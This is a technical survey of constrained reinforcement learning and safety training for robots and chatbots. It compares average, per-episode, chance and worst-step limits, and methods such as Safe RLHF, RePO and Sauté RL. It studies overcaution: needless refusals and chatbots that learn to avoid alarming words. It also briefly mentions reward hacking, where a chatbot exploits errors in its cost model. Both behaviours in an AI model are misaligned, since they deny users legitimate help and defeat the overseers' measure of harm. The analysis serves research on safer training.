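It also tolerates excesses smaller than ε. Müller and colleagues suggest training against a limit lowered by ε, so that a policy less than ε above the lowered limit still meets the real one. If ε shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4), the number of policies over the real limit grows no faster than K^(3/4), so their share still approaches zero as K grows.

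If a learner starts with no information about the environment, the strongest possible guarantee is that it will be safe in most episodes, because it has to try an unsafe action at least once to detect that the action is unsafe.

### Better rates and what they assume

Prior knowledge of one safe policy makes the problem easier. In 2023, before the damped method, Müller and colleagues reached a √K bound on strong violation with a multiplier method that starts from a policy known to stay strictly below the limit. Their example is a race car that stays on the track by driving very slowly. The learner repeats this policy for a first phase of training to gather enough data before it explores. The designer must also know at least a lower bound on the policy's slack, which is how far below the limit it stays. When the slack is small, halving it roughly quadruples the length of the first phase.

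After that phase, the method replaces the proportional penalty with one that grows with the square of the excess. Each further point over the limit then adds more to the penalty than the last, so one particular mixture of routes is best and the robot gains nothing by jumping between them. The squared penalty requires more computation before each episode than ordinary multiplier methods do.

In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni (2024) matched the √K rate with an efficient method that gradually adjusts the policy and the penalty on violations, and does not require a known safe policy. Zuo and colleagues object that such √K results do not establish last-iterate convergence. A bound on total violation allows a small share of policies to exceed the limit, and the final policy, which an engineer is likely to deploy,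 could be among them.

FlexDOME has last-iterate convergence and keeps strong violation nearly constant however long training lasts. It damps the swings in the same way as Müller and colleagues' method, and also trains against a limit lowered by a safety margin that shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/6). Earlier methods also used safety margins, but their proofs relied on offsetting. They compared the sum of all the margins with the sum of all the errors, so unused margin in one episode covered an error in another. Under the strong measure, the margin must cover the learning error in every episode, and FlexDOME's margin shrinks slowly enough to do so. The margin lowers reward, and strong regret grows like K^(5/6).

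"Nearly constant" violation can still be large. The proof allows the largest possible excess in every episode of an initial stretch, and the length of that stretch grows with at least the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. In the experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 10^(−5) because it was too cautious. FlexDOME then stayed close to zero violation in small random environments, while the comparison methods kept oscillating. The oscillations returned without the damping terms, so the tiny margin was not what had prevented them.

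Two other methods prevent slack from lowering the price. Pandit and colleagues study a supervisor that picks one of several ready-made controllers before each episode, after seeing conditions such as the payload or weather forecast. It computes a new price for every episode from current cost estimates. The price is zero if the estimated cost is within the limit, and otherwise just high enough to bring the estimated cost down to the limit. Where the estimated cost would jump across the limit, the supervisor mixes the two neighbouring choices. With accurate estimates, the delivery robot would go straight to a price of 4/30 and an even mixture of its routes. Past episodes affect the price only through the estimates, so slack does not accumulate. In simulations of a quadrotor and a building's climate control, strong violation was 6 to 9 times lower than with two methods that let slack accumulate.

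Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, keep a running price but put the positive part inside its update, which in simplified form is

price index ← price index + max(estimated J_k − d, 0) − R_k.

The penalty rises with the index. An episode under the limit adds nothing to the index, but its slack doesn't lower it either. Only the small correction R_k does. The setting is harder in one respect, because rewards and costs may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. But the learner sees the full cost function after each episode, including the costs of actions it did not take.

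When costs can change like this, it matters which policy the learner is compared with. Yu and colleagues use the best policy that meets the limit in every episode. They cite a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues, which shows that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than K if the comparison policy has to meet the limit only on average over the whole run. The learner cannot match that policy, which can offset violations between episodes and is chosen with knowledge of future costs.

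*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) gives one algorithm for both kinds of environment. If costs come from a fixed distribution, it bounds strong violation without requiring any policy to be strictly below the limit. If costs change arbitrarily, it bounds only weak violation and guarantees only ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best unconstrained reward, where ρ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the constraints at its worst step. With ρ at 0.25, this is one fifth. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also counts only excesses over the limit, and Zuo and colleagues list its bound as √K.

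| Work | Strong violation over K episodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs, 2020 | √K | Some policy meets the limit |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √K | The designer knows a strictly safe policy and its slack |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | A strictly safe policy exists |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | √K | No known safe policy needed |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2025 | √K | Costs come from a fixed distribution; some policy meets the limit |
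| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | Nearly constant | A strictly safe policy exists |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | √K | Some policy meets the limit in every episode; full cost function revealed; costs and transitions linear in known features |
| Pandit and colleagues, 2026 | √K for a finite set of candidate models | The set contains the true model; a strictly safe choice exists, with a margin the designer can bound |

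Apart from the results of Yu and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues, these bounds apply to environments with a finite number of situations, and they worsen as that number grows. They do not cover a neural network that steers a robot using camera images.

### When weak violation is enough

If training takes place in a simulator, a policy that crowds simulated pedestrians harms nobody. What matters is the behaviour of the system that the engineer finally deploys, and a bound on weak violation can be enough to guarantee that. Suppose the engineer saves all K policies and the robot draws one at random before each delivery. The expected cost of this *mixture policy* is the average over the saved policies:

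(1/K) × Σ_k J_k = d + (weak violation) / K.

If weak violation is at most B√K, the mixture exceeds the limit by at most B/√K in expectation. With B = 10 and K = 1,000,000 simulated episodes, the excess is at most 0.01 points. This calculation doesn't use the strong total, so an engineer who insisted on bounding it would accept a slower or more computationally demanding algorithm for no gain.

The guarantee holds only for the mixture of policies. An engineer who trains the alternating robot and keeps only its last policy gets a robot that either always takes the high street, at 40 points a delivery, or never does. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, make this criticism of earlier algorithms that learn without building a model of the environment. Those algorithms produce a mixture of a great many policies that is near-optimal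 only on average over many episodes.

They avoid storing all these policies by using an older theorem. With N constraints, some optimal policy chooses at random in at most N combinations of step and situation, and its action is fixed in all others. A robot with a single cost limit therefore needs to choose at random in at most one such combination. Their algorithm discards actions that the best policy does not need, learns how to weight the few policies that remain, and combines them into one. It measures violation during training by the signed total, which is suitable in a simulator but would not protect pedestrians if the robot trained on a real pavement.

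### The average inside each term

Strong violation rules out offsetting between successive policies, but J_k is itself an expected cost, so high-cost and low-cost outcomes of the same policy can still offset each other. Suppose a robot that has finished learning tosses a coin before each delivery to choose between the two routes. Its expected cost is always 25, which is exactly the limit, so its strong violation is zero. The robot that alternates between the routes has a strong violation of 7,500 after 1,000 deliveries. Yet over those 1,000 deliveries both robots take the high street about 500 times, at a cost of 40 each time, so they affect pedestrians there about equally.

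To count the breaches of both robots, the positive part has to go inside the expectation. For any policy,

E[max(C − d, 0)] ≥ max(E[C] − d, 0),

where C is the cost of a single episode. For the coin-tossing robot the left side is 7.5 points per delivery and the right side is zero. Pandit and colleagues mention this substitution as a way to remove cancellation from existing algorithms, but they decline to use it because it imposes a different and more pessimistic constraint. In the example, a limit of zero on the left side would force the robot to use the back way every time and cut its average reward from 8 to 6.

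In the basic version of the method, each J_k also averages over the conditions in which an episode might begin, so a controller may exceed the limit from some starting positions of the quadrotor if it stays below it from others. A second version applies the limit to each set of starting conditions separately and achieves the same rates, even if an adversary picks the conditions. This prevents a safe start from offsetting a dangerous one, but episodes that begin in the same conditions can still offset each other.

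## The case against offsetting between prompts in language model training

A chatbot's prompts vary far more than a quadrotor's starting positions. One user asks for a soup recipe and the next asks how to launder money through a shop. If the safety limit applies to the average over both replies, the harmless recipe can offset a usable guide to money laundering. The recipe doesn't reduce the harm to the crime's victims, so critics of averaging want the reply to every prompt to meet the limit.

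### Why Safe RLHF limits an average

Safe RLHF trains a reward model for helpfulness alongside the cost model for harm. Annotators agreed more often when they judged the two qualities separately (69% for helpfulness, 67% for safety) than when they gave one overall preference (62%). Dai and colleagues first state their goal as maximising expected reward subject to C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every reply the chatbot could give, rather than only on average.

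They then replace this with a limit on expected cost, because guaranteeing safety for all possible replies is "not straightforward using RL methods". They don't claim that such a guarantee is impossible, but it is difficult. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every token some probability, so any harmful text remains possible, however unlikely. Expected cost, by contrast, can be estimated from a sample of replies, and a Lagrange multiplier can enforce the limit on it.

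Dai and colleagues intend the limit to control the probability of a harmful reply, but it does so only loosely. Suppose no reply can score below −40 and the average must be at most −10. Almost 75% of replies could then be harmful if they scored just above zero and the rest scored −40. If scores have no minimum, the limit allows any share of harmful replies below 100%.

The trained models did much better than that. Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot from 2023, through three rounds of Safe RLHF. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still drew out harmful replies, and added these to the training data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The new prompts and labels presumably account for part of the improvement. The average also remains the standard objective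 for this kind of training, according to *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Removing the credit for harmless replies

In the two-prompt example of Peng and colleagues, the replies have costs of −10 and 5, so the average of −2.5 meets the limit. Safe RLHF therefore lowers the penalty on cost, and the next update puts more weight on helpfulness for both prompts, including the one with the harmful reply. Lowering the harmless reply's cost from −10 to −15 would improve the average as much as lowering the harmful reply's cost from 5 to 0.

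Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces C with max(C, 0). The two costs become 0 and 5, so their average is 2.5, and only a change to the harmful reply can reduce that average.

Peng and colleagues prove that this substitution recovers the goal Dai and colleagues started from. The average of max(C, 0) is zero only if the probability of a harmful reply is zero. They then look for the policy that minimises the largest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

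−E[R] + β × KL + λ × E[max(C, 0)],

where KL measures how far the chatbot has moved from the version it started as, and β sets how much that matters. If a policy has any chance of giving a harmful reply, a large enough λ makes this expression as large as we like, so the policy cannot be the minimum as long as some safe policy exists. If it has no such chance, the last term vanishes and the original objective remains.

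The proof lets λ grow without bound. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) gives a formula for the best policy when λ is fixed. The policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by exp((R − λC)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With max(C, 0) in place of C, a reply with a cost of 5 becomes less likely by a factor of exp(5λ/β), relative to a harmless reply with the same reward. That factor can be very large, but it never reduces the probability to zero.

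RePO raises the penalty after each batch:

λ ← λ + α × (batch average of max(C, 0)),

where α is a step size. A batch without harmful replies leaves λ unchanged, and no batch can lower it. Peng and colleagues stress that λ is therefore not a Lagrange multiplier. The theory behind multipliers relies on some policy staying strictly below the limit, and the average of max(C, 0) can't fall below zero. To keep training manageable, they cap λ at 15 for one model and 80 for the other. Once λ reaches the cap, a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh harm in the same reply, but extra caution on other prompts can't.

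Putting the positive part into a standard training algorithm takes some care. These algorithms learn from a reply's *advantage*, which measures how it compares with what the model was expected to produce. A reply can be less harmful than expected and still be harmful, so applying max(·, 0) to the advantage would pick out the wrong replies. RePO instead divides each batch by the cost of the whole reply. For replies at or below zero, the update pursues helpfulness alone. For the rest it pursues

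(helpfulness − λ × cost) / (1 + λ),

where the division keeps the updates for the two groups on a similar scale. In the Alpaca-7B runs, helpfulness also has a weight of 0.1, so at the cap of 15 the cost term has 150 times the weight of the helpfulness term.

### Results on two small models

The most direct test uses three sets of prompts, on which Alpaca-7B starts with an average cost above, near or below zero. On the third set, the average meets the limit although nearly half of the replies are unsafe. Peng and colleagues trained with Safe RLHF and RePO five times each, using different random seeds. At the end of training, about a third of each batch of 128 replies was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few replies under RePO.

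They also compared finished models based on Alpaca-7B and on Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from 2024. The comparison includes SACPO, which learns from preference data without reinforcement learning and also limits the average.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
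| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF met the average limit by almost seven points, even though nearly one in four of its replies was unsafe. This is the offsetting that Peng and colleagues describe. SACPO on the same model is a different case because its average of 4.12 missed the limit.

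It is harder to tell how much of RePO's advantage comes from removing the offsetting. RePO also had the lower average cost on both models, and Safe RLHF with a stricter limit, say −12, might have closed some of the gap. The closest match is on Alpaca-7B, where the average costs are only 1.35 points apart and 3.9% of RePO's replies are unsafe, against 9.4% of Safe RLHF's. The training also differed in other ways, though Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the positive part alone. On Llama 3.2-3B they trained RePO's policy with a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's, and for Alpaca-7B they used a model that Dai and colleagues had already released.

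The cost model in the table also supplied the training signal, so a chatbot could have learned to exploit its errors. As an independent check, GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for safety, and scores above 5 counted as safe. The roughly 500 prompts included 100 from the test set used for the other columns, and the rest covered physical safety, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. RePO still came first on both models. On the 100 shared prompts, GPT-4o rated 94% of its Alpaca-7B replies and 86% of its Llama replies safe, close to the cost model's figures. The improvement carried over less well to physical safety, where only 49% of replies from each RePO model were rated safe.

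GPT-4o also compared pairs of replies for overall quality, giving priority to harmlessness. For Alpaca-7B, RePO won 63% of the comparisons with Safe RLHF on the shared prompts and lost 18%. For Llama 3.2-3B, each method won 42%.

### What the harm scores measure

A stronger reason to reject the average lies in how the cost model gets its numbers. It learns from comparisons through the formula

P(people judge reply A more harmful than reply B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C_A − C_B))).

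The model predicts each comparison from the difference between the two replies' costs, and both replies always answer the same prompt. Adding 7 to the cost of every reply to one prompt would therefore leave every prediction unchanged. This means the comparisons give no information about whether a bad answer on money laundering is worse than a bad answer on explosives, yet an average over prompts adds their costs as if they were on the same scale.

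The harmful and harmless labels set the zero point of the scores, but the scores still don't measure amounts of harm. If the labels were the only training signal, a score would estimate the log-odds that annotators call the reply harmful. A score of 5 would mean a probability of 99.3%, and a score of −10 a probability of 0.005%. In the two-prompt example, we would expect 0.99 harmful replies out of two, although the average score of −2.5 is on the harmless side of zero. Lowering the harmless reply's score from −10 to −15 would change the expected number of harmful replies by less than 0.0001.

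Comparisons can also push a safe reply's cost above zero, which marks it as harmful. A prompt with K replies has K labels but K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons outweigh the labels as K grows. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* works through a case with two safe replies, one slightly safer than the other. If the safer one has a cost of −0.9, five replies per prompt are enough to push the other's cost to about +0.1. The calculation leaves out comparisons with truly harmful replies, which would pull that cost back down, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

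One remedy is to keep the average but change how cost is measured. The cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* outputs a number between 0 and 1, so a harmless reply can do little to offset a harmful one. But Dai and colleagues had earlier used a safety classifier's raw score as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less than with a cost learned from comparisons between replies. Comparisons may still be a poor basis for adding up harm, even if they are a good guide to which reply to prefer.

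RePO only partly avoids this problem. It ignores the size of negative scores, so safe replies can't offset harmful ones, but it still averages the positive scores over a batch. One reply with a cost of 10 counts the same as ten replies with a cost of 1, and if one harmful reply improves, that can offset another getting worse. If the cost model gives a harmful reply a negative score, RePO treats that reply as safe and trains the model on it for helpfulness.

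*Certifiable Safe RLHF* defends the average on practical grounds, arguing that enforcing the limit on each reply would be brittle because it would mean optimising for the worst violation. RePO avoids this by penalising the average excess rather than the largest. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* averages before taking the positive part, so its penalty in the two-prompt example would be zero. When the finished chatbot answers a user, however, the method can sample ten candidate replies and penalise each for its excess over the limit. In the paper's tests, this produced over 90% safe replies, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

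### High confidence in an average

An average measured on a finite set of prompts may be low by luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets some prompts aside and trains a candidate model on the others, under a constraint that adds a margin to the average cost in proportion to its standard deviation. It then runs the candidate on the m held-out prompts and computes

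upper bound = mean cost + t × s / √m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample. If the bound is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

HC-RLHF guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, for example 10%. This controls the risk of approving a model because of a lucky sample, but not the share of its replies that are harmful. For example, one model that Liu and colleagues trained had an average cost of −0.58, with a spread of ±16.70, over 2,000 prompts with five replies each. The limit was zero. If the spread is a standard deviation, a test on 4,000 prompts would add about 0.34 to the mean, and the model would pass at −0.24. If its scores also follow a bell curve, about 49% of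 its replies are on the harmful side of zero.

The guarantee also does not cover mistakes in the cost model, which HC-RLHF takes as given. HC-RLHF drops the harmful and harmless labels from the cost model's training and uses only comparisons. Those comparisons do not determine what level of harm a cost of zero represents, so a confident statement that the average cost is below zero has no clear meaning in terms of harm. The proof also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. An attacker who rephrases requests to get around the training breaks that assumption.

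In 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with δ at 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials would pass without a failure about 4% of the time, so the result fits the theorem. But every candidate passed the held-out test, so the trials include no case of the test rejecting a bad one. In a single run at each of five limits, the lowest being −12, HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. The cost model also rated 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's replies safe, though the guarantee would have held with a much lower share.

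### Needless refusals

A chatbot that refuses everything gives no harmful replies, so a higher share of safe replies may mean that more legitimate questions are refused. RePO could increase or decrease refusals. It doesn't reward lowering the cost of a reply that is already below zero, which removes one incentive for excessive caution. But if the cost model wrongly gives a harmless reply a positive score, low costs on other prompts no longer offset the penalty, and the penalty never relaxes.

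Such errors may be common. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that human experts judged 89% of Safe RLHF's replies to have correctly answered a harmless prompt or refused a harmful one. The figure was 7% when Safe RLHF's own cost model scored the replies. That 7% is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' finding that their cost models classified 85% to 96% of replies correctly, though differences in prompts and labelling rules may explain some of the gap. A chatbot trained on these scores could plausibly learn to avoid alarming words.

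Peng and colleagues did not test for this, since all their test sets consist of safety-related prompts. RePO's small gains in helpfulness show that it did not make replies to those prompts less useful, as scored by the reward model. The gains are little evidence of how a model trained with RePO would answer a novelist who asks how a character might pick a lock.

Later work raises concerns about safety training in general. *PolicyAlign* (2026) finds that most existing training methods make models less willing to answer the harmless prompts in XSTest. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) warns that continued safety training can cause unnecessary refusals. It proposes penalising departures from the original model's behaviour only on harmless prompts, so that training can still change the replies to harmful ones.

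### Separate limits for separate prompts

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) builds both concerns into the constraints. The probability of a refusal must be at least a set threshold for each unsafe prompt and at most another threshold for each safe prompt. Within these limits, the chatbot stays as close as possible to a model that is helpful but unsafe. The constraints avoid the problem of units because they use the probability of a refusal instead of a learned harm score, but someone still has to sort the training prompts into safe and unsafe.

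Hounie and colleagues give each training example its own multiplier, which rises while the example violates its constraint and falls only when it has slack. RePO instead applies one penalty weight to all harmful replies, so a prompt that is unusually hard to fix gets no extra weight. Hounie and colleagues also add a squared term to the penalty, because the ordinary Lagrangian theory does not hold for neural networks.

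Strict limits on every example can be impossible to meet, for instance if someone has mislabelled a prompt. A second version of the method therefore lets each example exceed its limit by an allowance u, with a penalty proportional to the average of u². An allowance of 2 on one example adds the same penalty as an allowance of 1 on each of four examples. This penalty discourages both large and frequent violations, whereas a chance constraint would let a small share of examples exceed the limit by any amount. In three fine-tuning tasks, one of them on safety, limits on each example reduced the largest violations and mostly preserved performance. However, the multipliers are tied to training examples, so a prompt that first appears after release has none.

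Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of the starting model. They sort each model's costs, measure the improvement at each rank, and require a weighted average of the improvements to reach a set amount. Ranks where the new model is worse count as zero, so when all ranks have equal weight, a model can pass while getting much worse at some of them. For example, suppose half of the starting model's replies cost −10 and half cost 10. A new model with half its replies at −40 and half at 50 has an average improvement of 15 and passes a requirement of 10, even though the cost of its more harmful half rose from 10 to 50. The guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no rank with nonzero weight gets worse, which Chittepu and colleagues say is typically close to true by the end of training.

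Conditional value at risk puts all the weight on the replies with the highest cost scores, so improvements in harmless replies don't count. With this weighting, a 3-billion-parameter model gave 97% safe replies, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, according to the cost model. However, its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, and its replies won fewer comparisons under the reward model. Weighting all replies equally gave 92%, no better than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used to train either model, GPT-4o-mini rated the tail-weighted model less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF less harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

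Even a separate limit for each prompt leaves some chance of a harmful reply, because the same prompt can produce different replies. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the limit to each reply. Without retraining the model, the method tracks how much of the reply's allowance for harm remains after each step of writing, and uses that amount to guide what comes next.

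## The case for limiting every episode or the worst tail

A limit on each reply protects the person who reads it, whatever the chatbot writes to everyone else. Researchers set the same kind of limit for robots and vehicles when a single bad run can cause irreversible harm. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) give the example of landing a plane, where a 99% chance of success may not be enough. They and others limit safety violations in each episode, or in the worst fraction of episodes, instead of limiting the average across all episodes.

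### What each limit forbids and allows

The table lists the main forms, roughly from most lenient to strictest. As before, C is the cost of an episode and d is its limit. The cost of step h is c_h, and w is a limit on the cost of a single step.

| Form | Requirement | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | P(C > d) ≤ δ | Breaches of any size, in a share δ of episodes |
| CVaR limit | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | Large breaches, if milder episodes in the worst fraction α offset them |
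| Almost-sure limit on the total | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | An episode that uses its whole allowance in one burst |
| Almost-sure limit at every step | P(c_h ≤ w) = 1 for every h | Costs just under w at every step, with no cap on their sum |

A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode breaches a limit. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* gives each kind of cost its own limit and its own permitted breach probability. With three kinds of cost and a permitted probability of 5% for each, up to 15% of episodes may breach at least one limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) applies the constraint to a robot's whole path, which must stay inside a set of safe states with probability at least 1 − δ.

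A CVaR limit also takes the size of breaches into account. Training algorithms often use the formula

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α }.

The best ν is the cost at the edge of the tail, and the second term adds the average overshoot beyond that edge. For the ten deliveries and a tail of one fifth, ν is 10 and the formula gives 10 + (0.1 × 140) / 0.2 = 80, as in the first table. CVaR still averages costs within the tail. A policy with no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 250 in the hundredth averages exactly 25 over its worst tenth of episodes, so it meets a limit of 25.

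The two almost-sure limits, both in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, allow no exceptions. One applies to each step and the other to the episode's total, and neither is always stricter. A limit of 0.1 points per step prevents any severe step, but 1,000 steps can still add up to 100 points. A limit of 25 points on the total prevents that, but allows all 25 in a single step.

### One unit of reward, one unit of damage

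*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares an average limit with an almost-sure one in a very small problem. An agent can go left or right. Each time it goes left, it gains one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and faces the same choice again. Going right ends the episode.

Suppose the expected damage may be at most 5. An agent that goes left with probability q each time does so q/(1 − q) times on average, which equals 5 when q is 5/6. Its average reward is then also 5. It goes left more than five times with probability (5/6)^6, so about 33% of episodes cause more than 5 units of damage. One episode in six ends immediately with no damage, and the worst tenth of episodes average about 17.6 units.

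If the damage must instead be at most 5 with probability 1, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Every episode then has a damage of 5 and a reward of 5, so the average reward is the same as before despite the stricter limit.

But the agent has to count. A memoryless policy, which depends only on the current state, treats the first choice and the sixth the same way, and any fixed nonzero chance of going left will sometimes produce six lefts in a row. The only memoryless policy that satisfies the almost-sure limit always goes right and earns nothing. Under an average limit, memoryless policies can match the reward of any other policy, which is why standard algorithms search only among them. The counting policy also satisfies the average limit and earns just as much, but the agent has no reason to prefer it under that limit, even though it behaves better.

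In a second version, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. Both agents now go left 8.3 times on average. The agent that counts damage always earns at least 5, while the one that chooses at random earns nothing in about 11% of episodes.

### Counting down a budget

Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") builds this kind of counting into the environment, so an ordinary learning algorithm can use it unmodified. At the start of an episode, the method sets a number z to 1, which represents the whole allowance d. After each step, it subtracts c_h/d from z. The policy sees z along with its other observations. Once z falls below zero, the method replaces the reward at every remaining step with a fixed penalty, −n.

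With a limit of 25, a delivery robot that has crowded pedestrians for 20 seconds has a z of 0.2. It can learn to squeeze through a queue when z is 0.9 and to wait when z is 0.2. A standard policy, which doesn't see z, would have to act the same way in both cases. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two paths that cross inside a hazardous area. Each path is within the limit, but a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing can exceed it, so the robot has to know which path it arrived on to choose correctly.

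The link to the almost-sure limit depends on the penalty being infinite. Any chance of overspending then makes a policy's expected reward infinitely bad, so a policy with a finite expected reward stays within budget with probability one. With a finite penalty, the best policy may risk overspending if the reward is large enough. Suppose the penalty n is 200 and a manoeuvre just before the last step would gain 3 points of reward, with a 1% chance of using up the budget. The expected penalty is about 2, less than the gain, so the best policy takes the risk.

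Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows, but the results of training do not improve as steadily. When they trained an agent to balance a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of test episodes with unusually high cost. Raising it to 10,000 or more brought some of them back, which they attribute to numerical problems. Their main experiments on this task used n = 200.

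Each method was trained five times, and each resulting policy was tested on 100 episodes. On a simpler pendulum task, the Sauté versions of three standard algorithms stayed within the limit in every test episode, while versions with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded it in some. On the double pendulum, methods that limit the average showed clear offsetting, as they learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Sauté RL performed best overall on the double pendulum.

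Its results were more mixed in Safety Gym, where a few episodes still exceeded the limit and a few others stayed safe by largely giving up on the task. A CVaR limit on the worst 1% of episodes did reasonably well there but failed on a task with a simulated arm. Sootla and colleagues conclude that using CVaR in place of an almost-sure limit can leave a significant number of high-cost episodes.

With z removed from its input, the double-pendulum policy was overcautious, leaving part of its budget unused and performing worse. If each training episode starts with a random budget, here between 5 and 100, including z also lets the operator later choose a limit in that range without retraining. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* uses the same kind of counter for a chatbot's replies.

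### Limits on the worst step

A limit on total cost does not suit harms that must not happen even once. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes checking each action at run time. At each step, the method derives a threshold from the remaining budget, the number of steps left and the context, and replaces any action whose cost would exceed it.

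Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, train the policy itself to keep its worst step mild. A separate constraint for each of 1,000 steps would be impractical, so their method, SCPO, uses a single one:

E[max over h of c_h] ≤ w.

SCPO records the largest step cost so far in the episode, M, and assigns each step the value max(c_h − M, 0). If four steps have costs of 2, 1, 5 and 3, the assigned values are 2, 0, 3 and 0, which sum to the maximum cost, 5. Because the maximum is now a sum, algorithms for expected totals can handle it once M is part of the state. SCPO then keeps each policy update small and uses a proven bound on how much the expected maximum can rise.

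Because SCPO limits the expected maximum cost, a policy with w at 1 passes if 99 episodes have no cost and the worst step of the hundredth has a cost of 100. If every step costs either 0 or 1, the expected maximum is the probability that an episode contains an unsafe step, so SCPO's constraint becomes a chance constraint. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their theory holds only in expectation and that violations remain possible after deployment. The follow-up paper, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, 2024), presents a method that bounds the worst step with high probability, and describes a hard guarantee as intractable for an agent without a model of its environment.

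In simulations with a limit of zero, SCPO brought the average episode cost close to zero for most of the robots tested, including a drone and a four-legged robot, while the other safe-learning methods did not. For a humanoid, however, SCPO had the lowest cost per step of any method but a higher cost per episode than several others, because its cautious detours made episodes longer. Which method is safest for the humanoid could therefore depend on whether a designer limits the cost of each step or the total cost of an episode.

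Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, address a different kind of offsetting, in which a policy behaves well in common situations and badly in rare ones. They require

E[future cost | situation s, action a] ≤ ε

for every situation and action that can occur under the policy. The people on the delivery robot's one dangerous street would be protected by this rule, since safe streets elsewhere no longer count in the robot's favour. The rule still averages over what may happen next. Zhou and colleagues want this, because a car that meets another in a narrow passage faces some risk whatever it does. A strict limit on each state could forbid the car to enter at all, so it would never learn to negotiate the passage safely.

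The algorithm multiplies the weight on task reward by exp(−κ × predicted future cost), where κ is a setting. When κ is 1, a predicted cost of 3 reduces the weight on reward to about 5% of its original value. This gives safety more relative weight in dangerous situations, but the algorithm does not keep increasing that weight until every situation meets the limit.

### When no policy qualifies

An almost-sure limit may be impossible to meet. Suppose a drone hovers one metre from a wall and gusts push it towards the wall by a random distance that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The chance of a collision is about 3 in 10 million at any one step and about 0.03% over 1,000 independent steps. Backing off by another 20 centimetres reduces the chance over 1,000 steps to about one in a million, but no distance makes it zero, because a bell curve sets no upper limit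 on how far a gust can push the drone. The same problem arises for a chatbot that gives every possible word some probability.

A chance constraint avoids the problem because the drone can easily meet a limit of 0.1% at one metre. The designer could instead assume that gusts have a maximum strength, which may be true of real wind, but would then have to know that maximum.

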